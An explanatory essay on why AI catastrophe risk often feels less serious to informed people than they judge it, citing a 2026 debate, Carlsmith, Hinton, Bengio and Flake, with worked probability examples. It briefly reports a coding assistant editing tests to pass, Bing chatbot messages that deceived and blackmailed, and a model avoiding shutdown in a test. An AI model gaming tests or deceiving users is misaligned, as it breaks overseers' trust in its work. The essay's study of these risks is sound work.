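# Why AI danger often does not feel as serious as informed people judge it to be

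## The observation and the terms needed to discuss it

Many people who know artificial intelligence (AI) well judge that it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some of them admit that the danger does not feel real, sometimes least of all when they look at program code or the numbers inside a model. People's feelings about other risks can also differ from their judgements. Some airline passengers feel afraid on flights they know are safe, and some smokers know the statistics but feel no alarm. The case of AI is harder because even specialists can feel calm, and because there is no record of past disasters to check their judgement against. Either the feeling or the judgement could be mistaken.

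One public example of the calm comes from a debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson chaired in New York on 17 March 2026. The transcript is in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). After Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned the audience about machines smarter than any human, Tyson asked Cynthia Rush whether such machines were possible and would kill everyone. Rush, a statistician at Columbia University who works on the foundations of machine learning, did not know. But she said that when someone puts a question to ChatGPT, an equation maps the question to the output, and that she was "a little bit cool" about the danger because "it's still math at the bottom". She found it hard to see this becoming "something so dangerous and bad", at least in the short term. When Tyson later asked her, half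 joking, whether there was evil math in there, she answered, "It doesn't feel like evil".

Rush reported feeling calm, but she also argued that a bigger neural network would never come to pursue goals by itself, and that engineers would have to build other machinery around it first. She gave no probability, so her calm could be a feeling, an estimate or both. The thought that "it is only mathematics" plainly calmed her, whether or not it is a good reason for calm. The word "growing", which Soares and Rush used for AI systems, had the opposite effect on Tyson. He interrupted to call it scary, and Rush assured him that nothing biological was going on.

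### What there is to see inside a model

Rush's remark makes more sense to someone who knows what a statistician sees on opening up an AI system. The training code, the program that produces the model, can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a complete example in 200 lines of Python code. *microgpt* lists what the file contains: some documents to learn from, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces and numbers them), a network architecture, an "autograd engine" that works out how much each number in the network contributed to an error, an optimizer that adjusts those numbers, a loop that repeats the adjustment, and a second loop that runs the finished model. "Everything else is just efficiency", Karpathy adds. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, a walk-through of the code, the file imports only Python's own modules for the operating system, mathematics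 and random numbers.

Commercial systems need far more engineering than these 200 lines, but in both cases the code specifies how the model learns and very little of what it will do. Nobody writes a line telling the model how to answer a question about bread or explosives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that programmers usually write the instructions for ordinary software by hand, whereas these models learn from data.

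An AI model stores what it learns in its weights. The model consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and a weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, the model makes mistakes and the algorithm changes the weights to make the next mistake smaller. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and together they determine what the model does with any input. Rush said that writing out the whole equation would take a stack of paper a mile high. At a tenth of a millimetre per sheet and 500 numbers to a sheet, the stack would hold about eight billion numbers, as many as a fairly small model has.

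Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. For example, a unit might have two incoming connections with weights 1.2 and −0.4. If it receives the values 2 and 1, it computes 1.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0 and passes on the result. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −0.4, and under a common rule that replaces negative sums with zero, it passes on 0. The activations differ even though the weights are the same. A large model repeats steps like this billions of times for each small piece of text, and printing the results produces long columns of decimals.

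Interpretability is research that tries to work out what a model is computing by studying its weights and activations. At the debate, Soares named it as one of the two biggest safety efforts, along with testing how dangerous models are. Rush objected to his description of it as finding out what is in the machines' heads. "There is no mind there", she said. In her view, scientists already know exactly what is happening, since they have the equation, and the difficulty is putting it into concepts people can follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". This need not contradict Rush's view, because a person can have every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer and not another.

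### The danger in question

Two further terms describe what worried people fear. Misalignment, in the broad sense of that same report's glossary, is an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The debate about catastrophe needs only a narrower sense, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Soares's example was Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. When someone asks it for a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. The example does not depend on malice, and Soares expressly did not assume any. He said the thing to fear from far more capable systems was indifference. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, replied on the same stage that a user who tells the system to do all the steps will get all the steps. Soares answered, "Sometimes." Schmidt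 also objected to using human words for systems that predict the next word. "Pursues" is such a word, but it can describe a pattern in behaviour without any claim about an inner life.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) distinguishes this from disasters that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, though he adds that one could lead to the other through war or the collapse of infrastructure. He also describes a danger that does not require an AI's aims to differ from its user's. In his scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI of superhuman ability for an airborne virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and the AI provides it.

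### Two judgements of one risk

An intuitive judgement of a danger, or "felt risk", is the quick sense a person has of it without working through reasons. A considered judgement is the estimate the person reaches after weighing arguments and evidence. The gap is a mismatch, in either direction, between one person's intuitive and considered judgements of the same risk. A disagreement between two people, such as Rush and Soares, is not a gap in this sense.

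People often state a considered judgement as a credence, the probability they assign to a claim. Credences obey rules that feelings do not, and one of these rules matters for anyone who expects to become more worried as AI improves. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence is p, and she thinks there is a chance q that it will one day be at least k times as high. Those futures alone contribute at least q × k × p to the average, and the average is p, so q can be at most 1/k. Someone at 1% should therefore give herself at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10%. Dread has no such limit and can predictably double with every product launch. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk partly in his work for the funder Open Philanthropy,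 uses the rule about credences to criticize people who are dismissive now but can foresee that the next generation of models will frighten them.

Feeling and judgement combine in four ways.

| The danger feels | The person judges it | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | An engineer sees only arithmetic in a model, hears out the arguments, and puts the chance of catastrophe near zero |
| Absent | High | A researcher puts the chance at 10% and scrolls through the weights as calmly as through a spreadsheet |
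| Present | Low | A chatbot's threats unnerve a user who has concluded that it cannot carry them out |
| Present | High | A researcher gives a high estimate and loses sleep over it |

What follows is mainly about people like the calm researcher with the spreadsheet. Carlsmith was one himself. He found the argument for AI risk strong enough to take seriously but could not make it feel real. Some of the people he met in the field were viscerally frightened, but of many others he writes that "their head was convinced, but not their gut". Judging by her remarks at the debate, Rush is more like the engineer in the first row. If so, she has no gap between what she believes and what she feels. Her remark is still useful because it expresses a thought that could also quieten the feelings of someone whose estimate is high.

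The unnerved user shows that feeling can also be stronger than judgement warrants. Carlsmith admits to a similar experience with a belief rather than a danger. He takes seriously, in the abstract, the argument that humans may be living in a computer simulation, but mostly doesn't feel its force. Then he saw a picture from a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town, and the idea suddenly felt more plausible. He had learned almost nothing, since he would have predicted such a paper with high confidence a year before.

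One difficulty missing from the table is that feelings, unlike credences, have no scale, so nobody can say how much dread corresponds to 5%, which is a low chance of rain but an appalling chance of a plane crash. It makes most sense to speak of a mismatch when comparing risks. If a person gives a deadly pandemic and an AI catastrophe the same probability and severity, but dreads only the pandemic, then at least one of her feelings is out of line with her own estimates. Carlsmith describes this kind of contrast in himself. He could picture the charred cities of a nuclear war and the body bags of an epidemic, but next to nothing for AI.

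### Fear, estimate and action

People discussing this topic often fail to distinguish three observations about a person: she shows little fear, she states a low probability, and she does nothing about the danger. Any of these can occur without the others.

Having little fear is some evidence that a person's felt risk is low, but it doesn't prove it. An electrician can feel strongly that a live cable is dangerous and still work on it calmly. Having little fear also doesn't establish what the person believes. Critics sometimes point to a "missing mood", the absence of an emotion they would expect from someone who holds a stated belief, but they need some further reason to conclude that the belief is insincere.

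A person can give AI catastrophe a low probability and still take it very seriously. A 1% chance of extinction, with eight billion people alive, means an expected toll of 80 million deaths, which is more than most wars in history have killed. Someone who accepts that estimate may think it ample reason to spend a career on the problem, while someone who says "30%" over dinner may not take the danger very seriously.

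People's actions alone are a poor guide to what they fear or believe. Carlsmith started working on AI risk while his gut still expected normality. By contrast, Soares told the debate audience that some employees of AI companies say there is a good chance the technology kills everybody, but keep building it because they trust themselves more than the next developer. Soares wants to stop those companies, so he is not a neutral witness to their employees' motives, but the combination he describes is possible. People also fail to act because they believe nothing they could do would help, or because they have a mortgage to pay.

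### Why it matters that the people are informed

Someone who has never heard the case for AI risk has an obvious reason to be calm. Informed people are worth studying because their calm needs another explanation. "Informed" has to mean knowing both how AI systems work and the arguments about where they might lead, since people can understand the systems without knowing the arguments. Nielsen reports meeting many sceptics who had never seriously tried to understand the best forms of the arguments they dismissed.

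A person can have both kinds of knowledge and still feel that the danger is less serious than she judges it to be. A missing fact cannot explain this gap, because the same person, with the same information, has both the feeling and the estimate. Even specialists understand the insides of models badly, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because her estimate already has to account for this ignorance. Either something keeps what she knows from affecting what she feels, or her feeling reflects something that her reasoning has left out. Nielsen mentions two obstacles, the strangeness of the idea and the unpleasantness of thinking about death on that scale. He offers them as reasons why people dismiss the risk, but they could just as easily dull the feelings of someone who accepts it.

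The debate offers conflicting hints about how common such people are. Soares said that Silicon Valley is "spooked" and Washington is not, which would mean that people closer to the technology are more alarmed. He supported this with a joke about resignation letters and one actual resignation.

Several kinds of better evidence exist. First-person reports can establish that the gap between felt and judged danger occurs in particular people and what it is like for them, but not how widespread it is. Research on model internals can show how much looking at code or weights should change anyone's estimate of the danger. Laboratory psychology studies, most of them about risks other than AI, can identify processes that make felt risk differ from calculated risk. Experiments that vary the description of an AI system can test whether wording alone changes how dangerous it seems. Surveys and records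 of behaviour can show what informed people estimate and whether they act accordingly. Trials of vivid scenarios, exercises and demonstrations can show whether people's feelings change at all, and whether their estimates and actions change too. Whether the feeling or the estimate should change has to be argued separately, because measuring the gap between them doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

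## What informed people report about their own feelings

Carlsmith writes in a 2023 essay that the danger from AI felt like an abstraction to him for most of the decade after he first heard about it, even as he learned more. He heard about it in 2013 from a man who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Carlsmith laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the man did not laugh. Carlsmith later read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the danger, and worked at the institute himself in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled the figure.

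### Nothing to picture

He had trouble imagining what a very capable AI would be like, or how it would kill him. All that came to mind was "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining either. When he asked someone in the institute's kitchen how to imagine an AI killing everybody, the man said "whirling knives". He also wondered whether he should picture the farmland he saw from a bus covered in computers, or a church being torn apart by robots.

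Carlsmith had pictures of AI danger, such as the whirling knives and the robots in the film, but none he could believe. He later realized that this was partly because he had assumed the real future could not resemble anything in science fiction, so he had nothing to picture when people talked about it. He now finds that assumption silly. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and it should not have been hard to imagine a smarter version. That would have helped him picture the machine, though still not the catastrophe.

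In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris described a future he considered both terrifying and likely, and predicted that most of his audience would find it "kind of cool". Nobody enjoys a talk about a coming famine, he said, but "death by science fiction" is fun. He included himself: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." For the famine, he could show a photograph of how his listeners' grandchildren might live. For AI, he showed an army of malicious robots but called it a caricature, because he feared a very competent machine whose goals differed slightly from people's, which nobody can photograph. He also joked that a Justin Bieber presidency was among the disasters that might halt progress in computing. The joke fits his claim that he was not frightened, though TED speakers have other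 reasons to joke.

People who can't picture the danger from AI tend to use analogies. Harris borrowed one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, saying that if a message from space announced that an alien fleet would arrive in 50 years, people would feel more urgency than they do about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but could kill its owner if it wanted to once it grew up. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a tiger's instincts are well known, but nobody knows whether people can build an AI that never wants to take over.

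In *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping people out at 10 to 20%. When Bartlett asked how it might do so, Hinton guessed at a slow, contagious and lethal virus, but said there were so many possibilities that speculating was not worthwhile. He had thought through a cyber attack on a bank in far more detail. In his scenario, attackers would bring down a Canadian bank and sell the shares it held for its customers, who could not recover the money because the bank would be bust. He had therefore spread his own and his children's savings across three banks, and said this was one of the few ways fear had radically changed what he did.

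Hinton may have worked out the details of the bank attack because he could do something about it. The attack has an easy remedy, and an ordinary person can do nothing comparable about a superintelligence. So we can't conclude that picturing the attack in detail made him afraid and that the fear made him act.

### Soldiers, patients and the year 1935

At first Carlsmith took his lack of feeling as a warning that his reasoning might be wrong. One of the people who changed his mind was Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world", she told him. An AI catastrophe would be concrete if it happened, so calling the risk abstract now is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it had not started yet.

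Grace's reply shows that "this won't happen" doesn't follow from "I can't picture this". It is not evidence that the event will happen, since people in 1935 could have had equally abstract ideas of wars that never happened.

Carlsmith adds two comparisons. A young man leaving for the front might say that he expects the trenches to be horrible and will probably see friends die, but he does not feel it while he is surrounded by flags, clean uniforms and his smiling family. Imagining harder may not help, because the trenches are so unlike home that he will almost certainly picture them wrong. Similarly, everybody knows that they will die, but it feels like news to a patient when her doctor shows her the scans and estimates how many months she has left. Carlsmith calls this "realization" and distinguishes it from belief.

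The soldier and the patient resemble the researcher who scrolls calmly through the weights. Both know the relevant facts and hold a true belief without the matching feeling. But Carlsmith could pick these examples because everyone knows how they end. Many soldiers have come home and described the trenches, and nobody disputes that people die, whereas people still dispute whether AI is dangerous.

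A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay described a closer parallel, from when New York City had only a handful of official COVID-19 cases. A friend convinced the reader that hundreds of thousands of people would die. The reader joined others in emailing their university to ask for remote classes and tried to get their parents to be careful at some big events, but "wasn't really feeling it" and was shocked when the university did move online. The belief was uncertain at the time but turned out to be right, and the reader took modest action on it before feeling it. The reader reported a similar experience with AI risk.

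### Meeting the machines

Carlsmith's feelings finally shifted through contact with AI systems. He had expected language models to improve fast and had no theory that predicted they would stop. When he tried the new models of that period, part of him was still surprised, and he thought of the words "fire alarm". Some time earlier he had spoken aloud to an AI and heard a human-sounding voice answer, as if on the telephone. He realized then that he had never quite imagined people talking to these machines. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced deceptive, manipulative and blackmailing messages, and around the same time Microsoft's chief executive announced that a race had begun. People worried about AI had been predicting strange machine behaviour and commercial races for years.

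Carlsmith also had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI system. The system instantly wrote each guest a personal message that required impossible knowledge of that person. He read his, felt a cold jolt and thought, "it's just like they said". After waking, he wondered who "they" were, since he was one of the people who had been saying it.

Trevor Levin, a friend of Carlsmith's, suggested the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" for being startled by something you would have predicted if asked. The clearest example in Carlsmith's essay is his reaction to the picture of the simulated town in the paper *Generative Agents*, though it concerns the simulation argument and not the danger of AI. Months before, a friend had told him that artificial agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it. He could not name an important difference between the paper and the old computer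 game The Sims, except perhaps that the new agents were smarter or that the picture was cute.

Better machines also changed the minds of older researchers, though their change is less puzzling. In the podcast interview Hinton recalled that a programmer struggling to make an AI do slightly more doesn't worry about "this stupid little thing" taking over. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, writes in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with humans that it was difficult to feel a threat. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress at reasoning. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but by the time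 he wrote the essay he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio calls ChatGPT's mastery of language "completely unexpected". If it was, he had learned something important, and becoming more worried was an ordinary response. Carlsmith's reaction needs more explaining because, by his own account, he had learned rather little.

Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that ChatGPT persuaded the public, but that he changed his mind because of an argument about the advantage digital networks have over brains. Identical copies of one network can study different parts of the internet and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weights. The copies exchange trillions of bits a second, while two people in conversation exchange perhaps ten. Cynthia Rush had found it calming that an AI is only mathematics, but Hinton became alarmed because an AI's knowledge consists of numbers, which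 anyone can copy exactly.

### The same old socks

Contact with advanced AI can also make it feel less frightening. Carlsmith, drawing on comments by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, imagines a person who has long dreaded the day when machines can plan or understand language. When the day comes, he is in his usual apartment, wearing his usual socks, and his back still hurts. He feels that this can't be the scary thing, because it is happening in the real world.

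Carlsmith adds that people get used to things fast, but this habituation is separate from the effect of unchanged surroundings. Unchanged surroundings should dampen a person's reaction from the first day, whereas habituation implies a strong reaction that fades as one impressive model follows another. He also raises the possibility that a feat such as beating humans at chess sometimes turns out to be weaker evidence of danger than people had supposed, in which case calm is the correct response.

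Carlsmith's worry also rises and falls when nothing has happened. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others he finds the argument suspiciously specific, because it seems to require all the AIs that matter to have long-term goals, deceive people together and then rise up at once. Grace suggested to him that a person can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the part changes from day to day. If she is right, his considered judgement changes as well as his mood, so anyone measuring the gap between judgement and feeling would have to decide which day's estimate to compare with which day's feeling.

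### Work, children and looking away

Bengio knew the argument for AI risk well before ChatGPT. He had read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its case about misalignment, but he now says he had not digested emotionally what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He had been in the field since 1986 and had built his identity on the idea that he was giving society something useful. Accepting that the work might be greatly destructive would have meant questioning his own worth. He writes that people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in a reassuring argument.

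In 2019, Bengio believed that human-level AI was far away, that its benefits would arrive long before it did, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems nobody had yet imagined. His calm may therefore have matched his judgment that the danger was remote. If attachment to his work misled him, it may have lowered both his estimate of the danger and his fear of it. Comparing the feelings and estimates of someone misled in this way would not reveal the error.

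Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, describes choosing not to dwell on what AI could do. In a clip Bartlett played on The Diary Of A CEO, Musk was asked what he would tell his children about choosing a career. He said that thinking about it too hard was dispiriting and that he needed "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. (The transcript divides these lines between Hinton and Bartlett, but Bartlett had just introduced the clip as Musk's.) Musk was talking about machines that can do everyone's job, not about extinction, but it is still unusual to hear this admission from someone who builds the technology.

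It is hard to say how much calm comes from self-protection. Carlsmith thought that many of the unworried people he met in the field were not guarding their mental health, "or at least, not very consciously". The qualification weakens his observation considerably, because people who avoid a thought without noticing cannot report doing so.

### People who are frightened

Some informed people do feel the danger strongly. Carlsmith met some who were depressed, and he warns that making the danger more vivid is not good for everybody. By 2023 Bengio was frightened too. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In his essay he writes that he constantly thought about his grandson, then 20 months old, and that on some days he wished he could go back to not thinking about the danger. A BBC headline that May described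 him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never said that. The headline of a later Nature interview includes a stronger phrase in quotation marks, "It keeps me awake at night."

Hinton's feelings are harder to classify. The journalist Ben Lazarus (2023) reports in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months when they met in May 2023, minutes after news broke that he was leaving Google. Two years later, Hinton told Bartlett that a person can see the threat intellectually but finds it very hard to accept emotionally, and added, "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet."

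What Hinton said next suggests he was less calm than that sentence alone could imply. He said he was 77 and would be "out of here soon", but he did not like to think about what could happen to his children, his nephews and nieces, and their children, because it could be awful. He must already have felt something about it to avoid the thought for that reason. The two interviews don't show whether his fear had faded since 2023 or he had become better at avoiding the subject.

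Hinton also called his figure of 10 to 20% "just gut". He based it on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems and are fairly ingenious. So his apparently considered judgement is partly intuition, and his emotions may conflict with that intuition as much as with any calculation.

### Trusting the witnesses

This testimony cannot establish how common the gap is. The witnesses are mostly well-known men who chose to discuss their feelings in public, and someone whose dread matches her estimate has less reason to write an essay about it. When Carlsmith says that he met lots of people who were convinced intellectually but not in their gut, he is giving an impression of his own acquaintances. Of the prominent witnesses, only Musk was building AI for a company when he described these feelings, though Hinton was still in the process of leaving Google in 2023. The testimony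 includes none of the engineers who look at weights and activations every day, whose calm would be the most interesting.

Informed people know what they felt better than they know why they felt it. In his essay, Bengio describes testing ChatGPT for faults and growing concerned over a winter and spring. TIME, which spoke to him the same month, describes a "visceral" reaction when he encountered it. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different causes, a slow accumulation of evidence in one and a shock in the other. Hindsight makes the cause even harder to identify. Bengio became more worried, so he explains his earlier calm by his attachment to his work. Had he become less worried, he might now be explaining his earlier fear, perhaps by the attention a famous scientist gets for warning the world. He partly acknowledges this, saying that cognitive biases are probably still affecting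 his thinking and asking people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

Harris called his lack of fear a failure to detect danger, and Carlsmith came to regard his as a mistake. Those descriptions are accurate only if the danger is about as serious as they judged it. If it is not, Carlsmith's gut expectation of normality was right during all the years he spent trying to correct it. He writes that if the whole thing proves to be a fantasy, he suspects he will have been "actively foolish, and maybe worse".

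## What code and model weights can show about danger

An engineer who opens a model's files and finds only arithmetic may feel reassured, as Cynthia Rush did by the thought that it is "still math at the bottom". But the arithmetic should reassure the engineer only if dangerous models look different from safe ones. Otherwise, she can't tell which kind she has by looking at the numbers.

### What the training code specifies

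The same training code can produce very different models. If someone runs Karpathy's 200 lines of code on a list of first names, the resulting model will produce plausible names. Running the same code on a collection of ransom notes would produce a model that writes ransom notes, though badly because the model is tiny. A person who reads the code but not the training documents can't tell which model it will produce.

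A large developer's code can reveal somewhat more. After training a commercial model on text, developers have it practise tasks, and a program often scores its attempts. Someone who reads the scoring program may notice a loophole, such as a way for the model to get full marks by editing the tests. They would then know that training may have rewarded cheating, but not whether the model found the loophole or whether a habit of cheating spread to its other work.

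Training data are a better guide than code to what a model will be able to do. A commenter on the online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* points out that every language model that is good at chess had a lot of chess in its training data, and predicts that the first models to act well on their own will have learned from examples of such action. The essay makes a narrower claim, that researchers understand the training procedure and the architecture but not the algorithm that a trained model carries out. Both can be right. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares training models like his company's to gardening. The gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, which roughly determines where the plant grows, but nobody can predict its exact shape.

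### A trillion numbers

Someone could read the weights instead of the code. Reading one weight per second without sleeping, a person would need about 31,700 years to get through a trillion. Even the eight billion in Rush's mile-high stack of paper would take about 250 years.

Someone who read through all of a model's weights would not learn whether it was dangerous. The effect of a single weight, such as 0.037, depends on the weights around it and on the input. Whole units are often hard to interpret too. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers found some units in language models that responded to one recognizable word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. A network can store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. If a model had a tendency to deceive, it would probably not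 be located in one place where someone reading the weights could find it.

People can judge many physical dangers by eye, such as a sharp blade or a long drop. They can't judge a weights file this way, because a model that sabotages its users' programs and one that doesn't both appear as columns of decimals. A researcher who scrolls calmly through one file would be just as calm scrolling through the other.

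Opacity is not in itself a sign of danger. The commenter who pointed to the chess data also objects that nobody can trace in detail what happens in the weather, a rocket's exhaust or the immune system, yet people live comfortably with all of them. One reply is that people can limit the harm from most things they don't understand. A drug endangers only those who take it, and a new variety of wheat won't resist attempts to control it. On this view, the danger of an AI system depends on what it could do and whether anyone could contain it, and neither can be determined just from the fact that its internals are hard to read.

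### The mill and the chess computer

The calm engineer's reasoning resembles a thought experiment in section 17 of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology*, which he began writing in 1714. Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts acting on one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and never to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind* reconstructs his argument that whatever perceives must be truly one thing, a single "I", which matter can never be because it can be divided forever.

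Leibniz's argument about perception has no bearing on harm, whether or not he was right. A mill that perceives nothing can still crush the miller's hand, and a visitor could predict this if she understood the gears and knew where the miller puts his hand. Leibniz held that no knowledge of the parts could explain a perception, but danger does follow from the parts together with their surroundings. The visitor will miss it if she inspects the parts one at a time without knowing what they do together.

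The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances from which a person can predict what a thing will do, such as a chess computer. From the physical stance, she works out its next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she ignores the electronics and relies on what the programmers built the machine to do. From the intentional stance, she treats it as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and asks what such an agent would play. Tracking the voltages would be exact but far too slow to be practical, whereas the intentional stance takes seconds, and human opponents use it all the time. For Dennett, saying that the computer wants to win is justified because it successfully predicts the moves, and it is compatible with the physics because both describe the same machine.

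Someone could correctly predict what the programming assistant that edits tests to make them easier will do by following every physical step of its calculation, but the calculation is so long that the prediction would come too late to be useful. The design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from what it was designed to do, works less well here than for ordinary software because nobody designed the mechanism that training produced. "It is trying to get the tests to pass" is a crude description, but it gives users a reason to lock the test files that they would not get from thinking only about the calculation.

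The setting in which a model runs matters as much as the level at which it is described. A model may produce a command that deletes every file in a directory. The command does nothing if it is only displayed on a screen, but it deletes the files if a user has connected the model to the command line of a company's server. The weights are identical in both cases, so even someone who understood them perfectly could not learn from them alone how much harm the model is in a position to do.

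### "It is only mathematics"

ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), which its author posted under the name Halvar Flake, argues for staying at the lower level of description when discussing large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Flake asks the reader to picture each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, so that a text becomes a path through that space. The model takes the path so far, calculates a probability for each possible next point, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. With the random choices fixed, the model is a function from (Rⁿ)ᶜ to (Rⁿ)ᶜ, where n is the number of dimensions and c is the maximum number of words it can take as input.

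Flake is baffled when intelligent people attribute ethics, values or a will to survive to such a function. He says it stops producing words when nobody runs it, and he compares asking whether it will wake up to asking a meteorologist whether his weather simulation will. When someone objected that a brain is "just some proteins and currents", he answered that human thought is the product of hundreds of millions of years of harsh selection, runs on hormones and enormous amounts of sensory input, and remains almost entirely mysterious. He adds that the probability of a given sentence is trivial to calculate for a model, while nobody can calculate it for a person.

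Much of this correction is fair. People who say that a model "wants" or "plans" something can easily bring in unsupported assumptions, such as that a model that avoided being switched off in one test was afraid, or kept scheming after the conversation ended. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), a position paper based on hundreds of thousands of research articles, reports that human terms are common in the field and becoming more so. It accepts that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argues that they can narrow research, as when scientists assume that a model must reason in natural language. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke agrees with Flake that language models map text to text and that brains are far more complex and harder to predict, but does not accept that people should therefore stop using human terms.

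Flake's account of safety gives a worried person little comfort. In his terms, making a model safe means limiting the probability that it will generate an undesirable sequence. A programmer can calculate the probability of one sequence by multiplying the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it. To find the total risk, she would have to add up the results for every undesirable sequence. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of only 100 tokens, and nobody has a mathematical definition of the undesirable ones, only examples. "We can't, currently, and that sucks", Flake writes of calculating the sum. He adds that for any undesirable output, someone can choose a context that makes it as probable as possible.

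Flake calls it unsurprising that an AI agent could become an "insider threat", because anyone who feeds a random sequence generator into a command line should expect anything to happen. He objects that people talk as if the generator had decided to conspire, which makes the technology seem "mysterious, scary, and magical". Experiments on wording can test whether such talk frightens people. Flake describes the danger in different words but does not say how large it is, and he does not conclude that people should feel calmer because a model is a function.

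Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reply to the blunter version of the argument in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that humans and tigers are "just biochemistry" in the same sense. An AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe, and it affects the world when people read its outputs or connect them to robots. They also accuse their opponents of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must resemble its parts. The ones and zeros in a computer can encode a photograph of flowers without making the flowers look numerical. Being made of mathematics has not stopped AI systems from playing chess or composing music, so anyone who expects it to stop them from doing something more complex in the future has to explain where the limit lies and how they know.

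This shows that "it is harmless" doesn't follow from "it is mathematics". It also rebuts Flake's claim that concepts such as goals don't apply to mathematical objects at all, since the same reasoning would rule out goals in anything that physics can describe. It doesn't address his complaint that people use the word "goal" without specifying what they fear, and it doesn't show that any AI system is dangerous. Safe systems, such as payroll spreadsheets, and dangerous ones are all made of mathematics, so knowing that a system is mathematics doesn't help anyone tell which kind it is.

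### How much a harmless look is worth

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A model is certain to consist of arithmetic whether or not it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is 1, and the observation should not change how probable a person thinks it is that the model is dangerous.

For other likelihood ratios, she converts her credence to odds and multiplies them by the ratio. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose she starts with a credence of 20% that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. She inspects the weights, and they look harmless. If a dangerous model looks harmless to the eye 98% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. Her odds fall to about 0.2475, which is a credence of 19.8%,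 only 0.2 percentage points lower than before.

Now suppose she has a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A dangerous model passes it 40% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Her odds fall to about 0.105 and her credence to about 9.5%. The same figures, for 1,000 models of which 200 are dangerous, look like this:

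| What she observes | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights look harmless | 196 | 792 | 19.8% |
| The weights look alarming | 4 | 8 | 33.3% |
| The test gives a clean result | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| The test flags the model | 120 | 40 | 75% |

The test is also consistent with the rule that today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's. A clean result, which comes 84% of the time, leaves her at 9.5%, and a flag, which comes 16% of the time, leaves her at 75%, for a weighted average of 20%. She can't count on the test to reassure her. For a clean result to lower her credence to 1%, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models.

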